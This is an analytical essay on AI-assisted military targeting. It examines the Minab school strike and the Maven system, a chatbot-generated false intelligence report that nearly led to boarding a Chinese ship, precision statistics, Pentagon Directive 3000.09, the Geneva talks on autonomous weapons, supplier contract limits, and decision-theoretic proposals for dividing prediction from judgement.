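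Counts of the dead have varied. Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* reports that the Iranian authorities announced 175 deaths, including 168 schoolgirls. In late March Livingstone reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. In early April Minab's prosecutor issued a final toll of 156. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) lists them as 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Bloomberg more than 150, including at least 123 children. If the prosecutor's list is accurate, the first announcement was wrong about the schoolgirls, since most of the pupils on the list are boys. The later totals nearly agree and are probably closer to the truth.

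The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran, and in July he said he doubted anybody would ever be able to say what happened. But investigators found traces of an American munition in the missile debris, and Cooper told Congress that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from Bloomberg, whose reporters interviewed more than two dozen current and former American officials on condition of anonymity. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays Bloomberg's account. The main military intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Commercial satellite images show that builders had finished the walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Some American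 analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

The New York Times had reported in June that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. Imagery taken seven years before the strike would date from 2019, but the pitch and the markings were already visible in 2018. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed the school and nobody recognised it.

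AI's part in the error is more disputed than that of the bad data. Officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its old classification, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said that some CENTCOM staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which developed Maven, denied responsibility for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Former officials quoted by Livingstone blamed people, not the AI. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

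These statements can all be true. The software may have worked exactly as the contract required, while staff believed it was doing a check that nobody had asked for. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them. If that happened here, people took the lack of a warning from Maven about the site as a sign that the intelligence was sound, an error of omission like the ones psychologists produced in flight simulators. Petraeus's point is consistent with this account, since a person can make the final decision and still rely on a check that never took place.

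Nobody has published how long anyone spent reviewing the school as a target. According to The New Indian Express, intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to weapons), lawyers and commanders all reviewed it, and their confidence that it was military stayed high throughout. Any of them could presumably have objected, but the file they were looking at described the site as an IRGC facility.

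Several reviewers provide much less protection than they seem to when they all rely on the same source. Suppose five people each have a 30 per cent chance of missing an error. If they work from separate evidence, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. But if they all rely on the same database entry, the other four will probably miss an error that the first one missed.

The Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists look for risks to civilians around a target, but Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut their number by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require a review, but officials said one could have reduced the risk. Bloomberg's sources attribute the cuts to Hegseth, and nobody claims that software took over the specialists' work.

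A slower process would have caught the error only if somebody had used the time to look beyond the database. Even hours of observation may not prevent a mistake. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after analysts had watched a car for much of the day and misread what they saw. At Minab, though, ten minutes with a recent image would probably have revealed the pitch and the separate entrance. Checking a thousand targets this way would take about 167 person-hours, or one day's work for 21 people.

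Without AI, the force might also have had to start with a shorter list of targets. This might not have saved the school, because planners gave high priority to sites linked to the IRGC's navy.

There was also no military reason to hurry, as there would be if a rocket crew might drive away. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, particularly in an operation "launched by choice". A UN investigation concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. This obligation is the legal duty of precaution, which applies whether or not AI helped to select the target.

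### The changes to Maven

On 22 September 2026 Bloomberg reported that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the Maven system. According to the summary in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building's use is military or civilian. CENTCOM has added more open-source intelligence, which gives analysts a clearer picture of civilian activity near a target. It has also tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

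The open-source material would have helped at Minab, since commercial images showed the playground years before the strike. The new procedures may matter as much as the software. But Maven still cannot correct an outdated entry in the authoritative databases by itself. An analyst who sees a warning has to get the entry changed, or the next planner will use the same outdated information. In 2019 analysts noticed the change, but the information stayed in their own system.

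Staff now have better reason to trust Maven, as some already did, but people tend to check a reliable tool less. Whether the changes make strikes safer depends on how much checking people still do. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself, which leaves that work to people.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the third case, AI supplied evidence for an operation and did not rank targets for a strike. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story on CNN on 18 September. During the war with Iran that spring, American forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account of how the report came about:

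1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
4. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board, and military aircraft took off.

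According to CNN, as quoted in Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), officials "dug deeper" into the report shortly before the operation was due to begin. They found that an AI tool had helped to produce it and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, so they called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

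This account comes entirely from CNN's anonymous sources. Four described the move to intercept the ship, two described the preparations to board it, and two described the aircraft in the air. The Pentagon and the Hawaii-based command that supplied the original intelligence did not respond to CNN. CNN could not find out what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

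People caught the error, but CNN's account doesn't make clear what prompted them to look, as Keating (2026) notes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*. Officials told CNN that there was no single standard for checking information produced by AI, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, so the discovery may have depended on one person's doubts. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

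One likely reason is that boarding a nuclear power's ship is a single, conspicuous act with high stakes, so any senior officer would want to know the basis for it. The Minab school was one of more than a thousand targets, and nobody involved thought it unusual. If this explanation is right, human review works better on targets that already look alarming than on those that look routine.

The length of the review is unknown, but no one caught the false report until aircraft were in the air. The analyst could have checked the chatbot's answer against the manifest. The commanders received the report in a format they were used to trusting. That format had been a fair sign of quality when a trained person had to do the analysis before writing it up. A chatbot can produce the same format without the analysis, so the format was no longer a reliable sign of quality, and the commanders did not know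 that.

Officials could clearly say no, because they did, and the only immediate consequence was a wasted flight. At Minab, a reviewer could presumably have taken the school off the list just as easily, but had no reason to.

A slower process would have been more likely to catch the error here than at Minab. An analyst who read the manifest herself could also have misread it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "before AI, we always had bad intel officers" who never asked where their data came from. But she said AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about its sources. An analyst who had reached the conclusion by hand could have said which line of the manifest it rested on, and a colleague could have checked that line. The AI also made the report quicker to write, but this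 matters less, because nothing suggests that an extra hour would have made the analyst doubt the answer.

### Has AI made attacks more precise?

Supporters say these systems make attacks more precise and so spare civilians. American officials made this claim about the strikes on Iran, and the companies that sell the software make it too. Hehir answers that the systems really provide killing on a larger scale, and that unarmed civilians died in the strikes. Their deaths don't refute the claim, because a more precise campaign could still kill civilians. Judging the claim requires knowing what "precise" refers to.

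A weapon is precise if it lands where its user aimed it. The missiles at Minab hit the compound on the target list, but the list was wrong, so accurate guidance could not prevent harm to the children.

In machine learning, precision is the share of flagged cases that are correct. By the officers' account, Lavender's was about 90 per cent. Whether this was an improvement depends on how often people working without it had been right. Even if it was, the number of mistakes also depends on the number of targets. If a system marks *N* people and a share *p* of them are correct, the number marked wrongly is

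*N*(1 − *p*).

If analysts working by hand had marked 1,000 people and been right about 80 per cent of them, they would have marked 200 people wrongly. Lavender's reported figures imply that it marked 3,700 people wrongly. The program would be more precise than the analysts but would put more than eighteen times as many of the wrong people at risk.

The three cases do not show how much harm is done in attacking comparable targets with and without AI, which is the figure that matters for civilians. Livingstone gives a rate of roughly 60 per cent for Maven's identification of objects, but that is a different task. Maven received the school's site with a label that was already wrong; it did not mistake the school for a naval building in a photograph.

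The best argument for the claim is about what the software could do. A program could compare every planned target with last month's satellite image without the lapses in attention that boredom causes in people, and it might well have detected the football pitch. War on the Rocks suggests going further and using AI to challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The revised Maven is a step in this direction. If the Pentagon recorded how many planned strikes people cancelled because of the new checks, and how many of those sites turned out to be civilian, it would have evidence that AI can protect civilians.

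### What the three cases cannot show

Nobody gave the same targets to a second staff without the software in any of these cases, so the number of errors that staff would have made is unknown. Wartime results can't replace this comparison, because commanders who adopt AI usually change the number of targets, the rules and the staff at the same time. At Minab, new software coincided with a rushed timetable and the loss of nearly all the civilian-harm specialists, so their effects are hard to separate. A force could partly remedy this by giving the same old target files, some with known mistakes, to officers with and without the system.

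The cases are also a biased sample. Journalists heard about them because something had gone wrong, or because officers were troubled by what they had done. An analyst who recognises a proposed target as a clinic and deletes the entry leaves nothing for a reporter to find. A strike that kills the wrong man where no investigator can go may never be recorded as an error. Counting the known failures therefore can't give a failure rate for either the software or the people who review its output.

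Most of the records that would help answer this question are secret. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab began in March 2026, and officials told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October they said that the Pentagon planned to withhold the report at least until after the congressional elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on. Members of Congress had drafted provisions to force the report's release.

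Records of which targets AI proposed may not always exist. Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it was not possible to determine whether AI had been used. If a force doesn't record which targets its software proposed, it can't later tell whether those targets were wrong more often than other targets, or whether officers spent less time reviewing them before approving them.

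## What do laws, policies and contracts require?

An officer who approves a target in twenty seconds may be breaking the law of war, a government policy or a supplier's contract, or she may be breaking no rule. The law of war requires her side to verify the target and weigh the harm, but it doesn't specify how to divide that work between people and software. National policies, a text that diplomats have been drafting in Geneva and the terms on which AI companies sell their models are all meant to be more specific.

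### The American directive, phrase by phrase

The US Department of Defense has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and reissued it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's glossary defines "operator", "failure" and more than a dozen other terms, but not "appropriate". The vagueness has a practical reason. A ship's crew facing twenty missiles has seconds to respond, and shooting down a missile at sea seldom endangers a bystander. A drone that searches a town for depots may have hours, and could kill many people by mistake. Any fixed level of judgement would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the town. But leaving the level open lets the department that wants the weapon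 decide how much judgement is enough.

The rest of the phrase is also open to interpretation. Judgement "over the use of force" need not mean judgement about each target. The officials who review a new weapon must check that people can exercise judgement "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", so a commander could make her judgements before launch and let the weapon choose targets afterwards. Designers are only required to *allow* judgement, and a screen with a working "reject" button does that even if the operator never rejects anything. Other clauses require the operator to use the weapon with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, and require her branch of the military to certify that she has the training to exercise judgement. None sets a minimum time for her decision or lists what she must look at.

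The directive is much more definite about who must approve a new autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all consent before formal development begins. They check, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended and that, if it can't, it will stop or ask an operator for further input. They also check that the plan for using it accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.

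The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, and for this one the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research. Testers must already have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's likely countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly. If the algorithms, the targets or the place of use later change substantially, the process starts again. A drone approved for use against lone sheds in a desert would need a new review before anyone sent it into a town. This review is a safeguard against the errors a classifier makes on buildings unlike those in its training data.

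Many weapons are exempt from this process: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and non-lethal devices such as some jammers. The US Department of Defense's 2012 edition withheld the defensive exemption from systems "selecting humans as targets", and the 2023 edition limits it to "materiel targets", meaning equipment. Neither edition bans weapons that select people, but both require the senior officials to review them.

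The 2012 edition also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing targets themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 edition omits that rule, but a weapon able to do this would count as autonomous and need senior approval. Both editions let the deputy secretary waive the review when there is an urgent military need. In 2012 the waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause drops that exception, although another clause still requires the armed services to have lawyers check every weapon they acquire.

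### Why software that proposes targets falls outside

The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, which leaves out most of the software in the Gaza and Minab cases. It lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform, so its rules on testing, training and clear displays apply to the software that flags the warehouse if that software is part of a missile system. The rules don't apply if the same software runs on a computer at headquarters and an officer passes the result to a pilot.

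Some weaker rules still apply. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, date from 2020 and refer to the department's AI capabilities in general. One of them requires personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care". But the principles don't require anything equivalent to the senior review, and "appropriate" is no clearer in them than in the directive.

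The directive also assumes that somebody can tell who selected a target, since this distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. It defines selection as identifying a target for engagement. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so a human has to make the assessment that it reserves to operators, as the legal scholar Sari (2026) notes. But if software identifies the warehouse and the operator accepts it after reading one line, she has formally selected the target even though the software did most of the identifying. The directive doesn't specify how much she has to contribute for the selection to count as hers.

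### The order to revise it, and the bill in Congress

NOTUS reported in June 2026 that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. As of mid-November, the 2023 edition appears to be the latest public version, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new one privately.

Opinions differed about what a revision would do. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the department would move too fast, and argued that taking people out of targeting decisions makes it easier to go to war. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition as a Pentagon official and helped run the aircraft-identification experiments, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the current text could adapt to new technology and that the military would want reliable weapons in any case. Commanders do have a strong interest in accurate weapons, but they have less reason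 to want slow reviews, and a reliable weapon can still attack targets that no person has considered.

Other Pentagon documents suggest where policy is heading. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine approved in April warns that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI, but doesn't supply them. In a January memo, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the armed forces to adopt AI faster. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claims that this memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That probably overstates the memo's effect, because in June a Pentagon official was still citing the directive as current policy.

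The official's own description of the directive was wrong in a different way. The official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", but the directive provides a way to approve weapons that attack without further action by an operator. The Pentagon may in practice keep a person in the loop for every critical decision, as it claims, but it could stop doing so without changing the directive.

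A statute would be harder to reverse. The Senate's version of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 would stop the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States or to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also require "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" when the military uses AI to plan attacks. NOTUS reports that the bill would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and make the Pentagon report incidents and share details of its safety tests with Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor in June, and Congress was still negotiating it in mid-November.

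The clause on planning attacks matters most for decision support because it would extend the directive's requirement for human judgement from the design of weapons to the planning of attacks, where systems like Maven are used. But the senators borrowed the directive's phrase without defining it. If the provision becomes law, the Pentagon's lawyers will be the first to interpret it, and they could reasonably argue that a brief approval by a trained officer is appropriate for a target that other staff have already checked.

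### Judgement, control and involvement

Campaigners for a treaty have preferred the phrase "meaningful human control" to the American wording, which refers to judgement. Control is power over the weapon and judgement is a mental activity, so a person can have either without the other.

Suppose an officer studies a depot for a week, then fires a missile that she cannot recall. She has exercised a good deal of judgement, but she has no control if children enter the yard while the missile is in the air. A second officer watches forty drones on a screen and can abort any of them, but doesn't know why each one chose its target. He has a kind of control but no basis for judgement. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude the second officer, since he doesn't understand the attacks he could stop. It might also exclude the first, depending on how long the missile flies. American officials could defend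 her more easily under their own wording.

British and NATO policies set a lower standard, or at least a less specific one. The British defence ministry's 2022 AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved in an attack just by pressing a button, so the strength of this requirement depends on how "context-appropriate" is interpreted. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words as the Pentagon's ethical principle, and also requires clear human responsibility.

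The Geneva negotiators combined the rival terms in their March 2026 draft, which called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. States that prefer either "judgment" or "control" can accept this wording, and "context appropriate" lets each state decide how much of both a given attack needs.

### What the expert group agreed in September

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers and has 128 member states. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the members asked a group of government experts in 2023 to draw up "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty, a political declaration or something else.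 The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The group's chair said the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts this. In a modern network, a sensor may find a target, a program may confirm it and any of several weapons may attack it, and the combination can change from hour to hour.

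He also points out that the description depends on what a system is *capable* of. Read literally, it could count a program that only analyses images as part of an autonomous weapon, because the program could supply information to one. States might then have to include the program in the legal reviews of new weapons that Additional Protocol I requires of its parties. The negotiators may not have intended this.

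The wording might cover some decision-support software, which the American directive does not. If headquarters software can pass targets straight to a drone, the two together are capable of attacking without anyone's intervention, even if an officer normally approves each target. But if the approval step is a fixed part of the system, the officer's approval seems to count as an intervention, and the system falls outside the description. The wording doesn't require the intervention to be informed.

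The report also affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The organisation accuses Russia, the United States and others of weakening the text. Just before the group adopted the report, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to preserve provisions that would make autonomous weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, which relays the Washington Post, negotiators removed all of these provisions, along with references to the weapons' design and development and a mention of ethics, and narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war. The article names the United States and Russia as the main forces behind the changes.

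The American delegates probably didn't object to these four words themselves, because the Pentagon's directive already requires AI to be "traceable" and "reliable" and technologies to be "explainable by relevant personnel". It also requires tests to show that the Pentagon's weapons "function as anticipated". A government can apply a standard to its own forces without wanting foreign governments or courts to hold it to that standard. But the deletions matter to an officer reviewing the warehouse, because if a weapon's maker can't explain why the weapon selected a building, she has little to examine, however much time she has.

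Kenneth Roth, a former head of Human Rights Watch, has claimed that negotiators also weakened a clause on human review of targets proposed by AI. Politis's list of deletions includes no such clause, so his claim remains unconfirmed.

### Two more years of talks

Members of the convention hold a review conference every five years, and the 2026 conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November. Campaigners wanted it to open negotiations on a binding treaty, with a one-year deadline, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) explains. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) made a similar proposal. An Irish-led group of 50 states had already suggested 25 days of negotiation in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting.

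The conference instead gave a group of experts two years to produce an instrument "by consensus" and recommend its legal status, with a binding protocol as one option. The conference's president explained that the mandate uses a milder verb than "negotiate" because some delegations objected to that word, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

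**The ICRC** regretted the outcome. It wants a binding treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or directly target people, and restricts the rest. One of its legal advisers, Georgia Haines, told WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) that such weapons can't read the signs that a soldier is wounded or surrendering, as a person can. The ICRC's line between people and objects is easier to apply than "appropriate judgement", but the treaty would restrict, not ban, a drone that attacks buildings resembling depots. Such a drone targets objects, even though its mistakes would kill the people inside.

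The United States opposed a binding treaty and proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. It largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls under the existing law of war. Russia also opposed a treaty. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's, diplomats accused the Russian delegates of deliberately stalling from the first day, while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. Israel was also opposed, and Britain had declined to support the Irish statement. WGCU lists France and Germany among the 50 states that wanted a timetable for binding rules, but Antena 3 puts them among those that preferred a non-binding agreement.

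Counts of the states on the other side vary because they measure different commitments. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that favour a binding one. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 supported binding rules within a fairly short time. By September, 76 had asked to start negotiating from the experts' text. Fewer states have made the more definite commitments, but 70 of those 76 belong to the convention and make up more than half its members.

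Any one member of the convention can block a decision, even if a majority supports it. The convention has produced no new law on weapons for 30 years, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). States that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions eventually negotiated elsewhere and signed treaties without the countries that objected. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. Their treaty would not bind the states that make the most advanced ones, but it might still influence them. The United States never ratified the landmine treaty, yet over time it stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stocks. But several European states have recently left that treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

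Opponents of a new treaty on autonomous weapons say that the law of war already covers every weapon, and they are right about the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution. The treaty's supporters answer that autonomous weapons raise new problems. The existing rules assume that a person is making a decision, but don't specify what must be left to that person. Compliance would be hard to check with or without a new treaty. An inspector can count landmines, but a software setting may be all that determines whether a drone waits for an operator's consent before it attacks.

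### When the supplier sets the limits

Companies that make AI models can also impose conditions on their use. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran inside Maven, refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". On 27 February 2026 it rejected Anthropic's conditions, and Hegseth directed officials to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that the government regards as a danger to its systems. OpenAI, a competitor, quickly signed a contract that accepted any lawful use. This account comes from Human Rights Watch, which published it in early March and openly sides against the Pentagon in it.

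The government has a serious argument for setting the limits itself. Voters and Congress can hold it to account for how it fights, but they have no such power over a company. The Pentagon holds its own people responsible for using AI lawfully, so they can reasonably ask for the power to decide. A supplier's conditions could also cause trouble if a commander and the company's lawyers disagreed about whether an air-defence system was "fully autonomous" while missiles were on their way.

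In the company's favour, a developer knows better than its customer where a model fails, and selling a product for a purpose it can't serve safely may be wrong even when it is legal. A contract that allows "any lawful use" is also only as strict as the law. The Senate's clause on human judgement was not in force, and the Pentagon can revise or waive its own directive. Such a contract would allow a fully autonomous weapon that obeyed the law of war. A supplier that accepts those terms leaves decisions about human judgement to the customer.

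The security-risk label is harder to defend than the Pentagon's demand. A government that dislikes a supplier's conditions can buy from another supplier, as the Pentagon did. Labelling the supplier a security risk goes further and may discourage other companies from voicing doubts. If the Pentagon sincerely believed that Anthropic might withdraw its model during a war, it had some reason to worry about supply. But it kept using Claude in Maven, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

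The dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth was about autonomous weapons, but the use of AI that mattered most at the time was decision support. The United States attacked Iran the day after Hegseth rejected Anthropic's conditions, and Claude helped to rank the targets. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic's condition ruled out weapons that select and engage targets with "no human involvement". People approved the strikes on Iran, so that condition would not have forbidden Claude's role in them or required anyone to spend longer examining the school in Minab.

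Regulation by contract also has a weakness. A condition binds only the company and the customer that agree to it, and the customer can switch suppliers in a day. The Pentagon would find a condition much harder to avoid if every leading supplier insisted on it, but the quick agreement with OpenAI suggests that this would be difficult to arrange.

### Would a twenty-second approval be enough?

Suppose software proposes the warehouse as a target, and an officer approves a strike by a homing missile after twenty seconds, having read only the address, the score and the casualty estimate. By one officer's account, Israeli officers took about that long to check a name from Lavender.

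| Rule | Does it cover her approval? | Would twenty seconds satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Yes | Only if others had properly verified the target and she had good grounds to rely on them |
| Directive 3000.09 | It covers the missile, but not the software | Probably, since an operator selected the target |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | Yes | Doubtful, but they set no test |
| The Senate's clause on planning attacks | Yes, if Congress enacts it | It depends on the meaning of "appropriate" |
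| Meaningful human control | As a proposed standard | No, because she can stop the strike but doesn't understand it |
| The expert group's elements | Probably not | Her approval counts as an intervention, so the limits on autonomous weapons would not apply |
| Anthropic's condition on weapons | Yes | Yes, because a person was involved |
| "Any lawful use" | Yes | Yes, if the strike was lawful |

The law of war is the oldest rule in the table and one of the strictest. It requires doing everything feasible to verify a target, and since no rocket crew was about to drive away, that plainly included opening the video. Her side could reply that the duty falls on everyone involved, and that analysts had spent an hour on the file before it reached her. That is a good defence if the analysts looked at the building, but not if they all copied an old database entry, as seems to have happened at Minab.

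A lawyer could read the American formula just as strictly, arguing that twenty seconds is appropriate for a tank in open desert but not for a warehouse beside a family home. The directive and the Senate's clause allow that reading but do not require it, so an officer with a queue of targets has no text to cite when she asks for more time.

A required minimum review time would help her a little, but she could leave a file open for ten minutes without reading it, and somebody would have to find out what she did. The Senate bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons, but in this strike an officer aimed the missile at a building she had approved. Congress would have no reason to ask how long she took unless the warehouse was actually a civilian building, such as a bakery, and somebody outside the force discovered it.

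## Can machines predict while people supply the values?

Most rules on military AI call for human judgement without specifying which part of a decision needs it. In 2021, DeWees and colleagues, two US Air Force majors and a second lieutenant, proposed that machines should work out what could happen and how likely it is, and people should decide how much each result matters. If this division works, a force could automate most of the work on a target and still leave the moral part of the decision to an officer.

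### Four steps in a decision to attack

DeWees and colleagues think it a mistake to ask whether algorithms or people should make life-and-death choices, because every choice consists of several steps. Their example is a pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles:

1. She lists her alternatives. She can attack from long range, or from close in, which is more dangerous but more likely to succeed.
2. She lists the possible results. She may destroy the missile or fail to, and in either case she may live or die.
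3. She estimates how likely each result is under each alternative.
4. She decides how much each result is worth, on a single scale that covers the mission, her own life and the lives of enemies and bystanders.

After that, only arithmetic remains. For each alternative *a*, she multiplies the value *U* of every possible result *r* by its probability and adds up the products:

*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*r* | *a*) × *U*(*r*).

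She then picks the alternative with the highest total, which is called its expected utility. Pilots don't do this calculation in the cockpit, and the three officers don't suggest they should, but a machine can do it if somebody supplies all the numbers.

DeWees and colleagues would give the first three steps to machines, with occasional human input, and keep the fourth entirely for people. A machine can examine far more alternatives than a pilot can. It should also be better at estimating probabilities, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they remember examples of it. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) gives some support to this low opinion of human estimates. It studied about 2,000 national security officials and found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". DeWees and colleagues concede that the machines also still need much improvement.

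A commander would supply her values as points. In their example, she gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing one of her own fighter jets. Destroying one carrier without loss is then worth 1,000 points. Destroying two carriers and losing two fighters is also worth 1,000 (2,000 − 1,000), so she shouldn't mind which of these happens. If she strongly prefers one, the points don't reflect her values and she should change them.

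Under the same points, destroying one carrier while losing two fighters scores zero, the same as staying at home, and losing a third fighter makes the attack worse than doing nothing. Few admirals would spare an enemy carrier to save three fighters, so few would keep these numbers after seeing that result. Assigning points has the advantage of exposing this problem, which a phrase like "acceptable losses" would not have done.

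The values a commander assigns can also change what the machine recommends. Suppose a long-range attack has a 60 per cent chance of destroying a carrier and a 10 per cent chance of losing a fighter, while a close attack has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the carrier and a 40 per cent chance of losing a fighter. If the commander values the carrier at 1,000 points and a fighter at 500, the long-range attack scores 550 and the close one 600, so the machine recommends the close attack. If the commander values a fighter at 1,000 points instead, the same probabilities give scores of 500 and 400, and the machine recommends the long-range attack.

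### When prediction becomes cheap

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) use economics to arrive at a similar division. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of what people need to use with it, namely good data and clear judgement. In an earlier essay, they compare this to people wanting more butter when bread gets cheaper. Software that flags a thousand buildings a day is of little use if nobody at headquarters can say which ones are worth attacking.

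By "judgment" they mean deciding what the payoffs are, the fourth step. This is narrower than the ordinary sense of the word, which also covers weighing doubtful facts. Whether a machine can replace a person depends on how much relevant data there is and whether someone can specify the payoffs clearly beforehand. The earlier essay *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) sets out the four combinations of these conditions, with a military example of each.

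| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Machines have the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

Ordering spare parts belongs in the first box because an air force has years of records on engine failures, and nobody disputes that aircraft should be able to fly. Strategy is the opposite, since each war is different and people disagree about its purpose.

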